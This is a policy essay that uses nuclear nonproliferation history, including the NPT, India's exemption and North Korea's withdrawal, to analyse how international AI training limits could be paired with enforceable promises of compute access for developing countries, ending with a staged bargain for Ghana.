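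This is a good record, but the promise was modest and the members had chosen its size themselves. The agency also relies on extra contributions, many of them from the United States. Ford (2018), in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, says the country had given more than $374 million since 2010. From 2011 to 2017 it provided nearly a third of the extra money for technical cooperation, more than the next eleven donors combined. The projects were useful (one helped Panama raise its rice yield by half), but a change in US policy could end many of them.

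Complaints about Article IV of the NPT are often about technology rather than money. In the United Nations record of a preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference, a group of states called restrictions on peaceful nuclear exports to developing countries "inconsistent with the Treaty". The Vienna Group of Ten, made up mostly of rich Western countries, replied that the treaty's controls create the basis for such exports. The two sides cannot settle the argument from the text, because "the fullest possible exchange" does not specify an amount. An AI bargain could promise a fixed number of chip-hours a year, so anyone could check whether the supplier had delivered them.

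### Aid targets and AI pledges

In 1970 the UN General Assembly asked rich countries to use their "best efforts" to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid by the middle of the decade. As a group they have never reached that target, and in 2024 they gave about 0.33 percent. Unlike most of them, Britain wrote the target into law in 2015, but its government cut aid to 0.5 percent in 2021 and in 2025 announced a further cut to 0.3 percent by 2027. The law required only that a minister explain the shortfall to Parliament. A frontier state could break a promise of AI access just as easily if nobody outside its own government could enforce it.

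The best-known American pledge on AI access dates from September 2024, when the U.S. Department of State's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024) announced more than $100 million to help developing countries use AI. The individual pledges were of very different kinds. Amazon offered $10 million in cloud credits, while Anthropic and OpenAI offered about $1 million each in access to their models. Microsoft listed more than $12 billion of investment in data centres, internet connections and training, and presumably hoped to earn much of it back. The State Department offered $10 million, "subject to the availability of funds".

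The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI invited expressions of interest until 31 January 2025, eleven days after a new president took office. A year later its status was unclear, according to Okolo's *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (2026). The government had also closed USAID, the agency that ran many of its digital aid programmes. Okolo mainly criticises the government, so some of the companies may still have delivered their credits and training. American help has not stopped completely. In March 2026 the State Department advertised a single $4 million grant, again subject to available funds, according to HigherGov's *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

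The proposed Global Fund for AI has made less progress. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggested starting it with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. It also noted that several other AI funds had been announced without a clear source of money. In February 2026 Guterres called for $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In Shanghai that July he was still promising to present recommendations soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

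Two other plans have moved faster. A UN-backed network of AI training centres, with members from 19 countries and organisations, opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began carrying out their AI 10 Billion Initiative in October, starting with five countries. It is too early to tell how much of the money will arrive.

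### Nuclear suppliers and their own conditions

India's 1974 nuclear test gave suppliers a strong reason to tighten their rules, as IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* notes. In 1978 the US Congress barred major nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states that refused safeguards on all their facilities. After a grace period of about two years, the rule also applied to existing contracts.

In one of those contracts, the United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for thirty years. India accepted inspections at Tarapur but refused them at some of its other sites, and it objected that the United States was changing the terms of a signed agreement. President Jimmy Carter sent more fuel in 1980, after the Senate allowed it by a margin of two votes. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. The United States lost a customer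 because of the new condition, and India still did not accept inspections at all of its sites.

The condition became much more effective once other suppliers adopted it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did so in 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, but exempted contracts already signed. This left India with few places to buy uranium, and by 2008 a fuel shortage had cut its reactors to about half their capacity. Even so, India had not joined the NPT, and it had tested more weapons in 1998.

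The suppliers gave way first. President George W. Bush wanted closer ties with India, partly to balance China, and American companies hoped to sell reactors there. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the 1992 condition, and Congress approved a nuclear trade agreement the following month. India promised to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and to continue its voluntary pause in nuclear testing. It kept its weapons, and the other eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors.

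Supporters could fairly say that inspections at 14 reactors were better than what sixteen years of refusal had achieved. But countries that had given up nuclear weapons, partly in return for nuclear trade, saw India get that trade while keeping its weapons. China soon agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, another country outside the treaty, and argued that an older deal covered them. The states that complained about export restrictions at the preparatory meeting wanted easier trade for treaty members but a firm rule for other countries, and they reaffirmed a 1995 decision that new supply deals should require full safeguards.

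If a country has a large market and a frontier state wants it as an ally, it could conclude from India's example that it may do better to stay out of an AI bargain and wait for an exemption. A country without these advantages, such as Malawi, could not expect one.

### Chips sold without safety conditions

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which would have set quotas on the advanced AI chips that most developing states could buy. The Trump administration cancelled it in May and has since promoted exports. Okolo criticises the rule for holding poorer countries back, but the United States could also have used the quotas to bargain for safety commitments. It now uses export rules mostly to keep chips away from China, and these rules do not generally limit what other buyers may train.

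The US government still wins concessions from countries that want to avoid its restrictions on trade and immigration. Okolo reports that Malaysia tightened its controls on chip smuggling, while Eswatini and Rwanda agreed to accept people deported from the United States. Malaysia's controls would help enforce a limit on dangerous AI, but the deportation agreements are unrelated to one, and a government that has already made such a concession may be less willing to make another for safety.

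A safety condition added later would face the same problem as the 1978 law. If it covered chips already sold, buyers could object that the seller had changed the terms. If it exempted them, it would take years to have much effect. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips that last five years each, and it replaces a fifth of them every year. Three years after the condition begins, 40,000 of the original chips would still be exempt. Running at 40 percent of a top speed of 10^15 operations per second each, the original 100,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP, the bottom of Stauffacher's range for binding rules, in about a month.

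Exporters could avoid much of this delay by writing modest requirements into contracts now, such as registering chips and admitting inspectors. Buyers would be more likely to comply if China set the same requirements, since they could otherwise turn to Chinese chips, as India turned to French nuclear fuel.

### Ways to make the promises firmer

The simplest remedy is to pay in stages, each after an inspection. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria links its payments to agreed targets, and it has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. The UN's financing report recommends the same method for AI. The remaining payments must be worth more to the state than it could expect to gain by cheating. It would be better to let inspectors hold back money for a new computing centre than cut off a clinic's diagnostic software, because losing the software would punish patients for something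 their government did.

Staged payment protects the supplier, but the recipient still has to trust the supplier to make the next payment. A third party can hold the money instead. Donors to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, sign legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells investors bonds backed by the pledges, Gavi gets the proceeds at once, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Frontier states could fund AI access in the same way, with a trustee releasing the money when inspectors report that a recipient has complied. The inspectors would have to be independent of the donors, or a donor could stop the payments by inventing a violation.

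Money in an account can't keep a foreign model running, so recipients also need more than one supplier. Bioni and colleagues recommend diversified supply and "continuity clauses", which would require providers to maintain service during a disruption. The US-India agreement included something similar because of India's experience with Tarapur. The United States promised to help India build a fuel reserve and, if supplies stopped, to work with countries such as Russia and France to restore them. For AI, the suppliers should be under different governments, since one order from Washington could stop every American company at once. The suppliers would also need to agree to suspend service together if inspectors confirmed a violation, and to take over the customers of any supplier that left over some other dispute.

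Guaranteed notice gives a recipient time to switch. Either side can end the US-India agreement with a year's notice, whereas foreign users of Anthropic's models lost access within hours in June 2026. But a long notice period could also help a recipient that is cheating. Under the same assumptions as before, about 240 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the superintelligence draft, in four months. A treaty could let inspectors stop large training runs the day they found a violation, while hospitals and tax offices kept their ordinary services for a year.

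The frontier states should also lose something if they cross the limit. The NPT set no penalty for nuclear powers that fail to disarm, and *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds strong stated support for the treaty but weak follow-through. An AI treaty has to avoid punishing the wrong country, as it would if it ended Malawi's computing access because an American company trained a forbidden model. Releasing Malawi from the limit would be fairer but might make the world more dangerous. It would be safer to make the frontier state forfeit a deposit to the recipients, and to let the recipients stop helping that state with tasks such as checking chip shipments.

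### When a party leaves

An agreement can also fail because a member leaves lawfully. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly provide for a single country that wants to leave before the goal is reached.

Finke proposes capping AI training for a fixed term of five years. If the members had not agreed by then on conditions for raising the cap, they could extend it for two years or let it end. A member could leave early because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. That is fairly short, since only about 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

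A short notice period suits a frontier state worried about a rival, but it is bad for a country that relies on that state's computers. If the United States left and its promises of access ended with its membership, a health ministry relying on that access would have four months to replace its systems. The promises should therefore outlast membership, at least for ordinary services. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off one another's computers, so a great power would keep to the agreement mainly to protect its reputation. The United States used the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's withdrawal clause to leave in 2002, despite Russia's objections.

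A recipient could also leave and keep what it had received. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal before the notice period ended. In 1994 it agreed to a staged bargain with the United States, under which it would freeze its plutonium production in exchange for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors. Suppliers would deliver the key reactor parts only after the IAEA was satisfied with North Korea's past accounts of its nuclear material.

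Both sides fell short. Oil shipments often came late, and the reactors, planned for 2003, were barely under construction in 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea worked secretly on enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil in late 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. Many governments do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea still tested a bomb three years later. The staging worked in part. North Korea made no plutonium at the frozen site for eight years and never got the key reactor parts, but it was able to cheat by enriching uranium, which the freeze did not cover.

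### A staged bargain with Ghana

Suppose the frontier states offer Ghana $100 million over five years and deposit the money with the World Bank. They also deposit a $40 million guarantee, which they get back at the end if they have kept their word. Independent inspectors decide whether each side has complied.

| Point in the bargain | Who could cheat, and how | What the cheat would lose |
|---|---|---|
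| Before Ghana acts | The frontier states could fail to deposit the money | Ghana's support; Ghana has given up nothing yet |
| Ghana passes the limit into law and receives $20 million for power lines and training | Ghana could stop enforcing the law | The remaining $80 million |
| Inspectors visit, and Ghana receives $30 million and a monitored cloud account | Ghana could hide a data centre from them | The same $80 million and the cloud account, if they find it |
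| The cloud service is running | The supplier could cut it off over an unrelated dispute | Part of the guarantee, which pays for a replacement |
| Ghana receives chips worth $30 million | Ghana could use them for a forbidden training run | The last $20 million and any new agreement |
| Ghana receives the last $20 million | Either side could stop complying | Only the chance of a new agreement, once the guarantee has gone back |
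| Any time during the five years | A frontier state could train a forbidden model | The guarantee and Ghana's help with chip shipments |

Delivering the chips weakens the suppliers' position, because Ghana becomes more able to cheat and has less left to lose. How much this matters depends on the limit. At the price Scher and colleagues give for Nvidia's H100s, $30 million would buy about 960 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month but would need more than eight years to reach 10^26. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the suppliers would do better to keep the chips in a monitored centre and give Ghana guaranteed use of them. Under either limit, both sides should agree on terms for the next five years, and the frontier states should deposit the money for those years, before Ghana receives the last payment.

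The guarantee would do little to restrain the frontier states. Abecassis and colleagues project that one leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027, so another $40 million would hardly matter to a company willing to pay that. If a hundred countries had the same agreement, the frontier states would forfeit $4 billion, more than the cost of the run. But a government that expected a forbidden model to give it a decisive advantage over its rival would probably still pay, so Ghana would need the United States and China to inspect each other.
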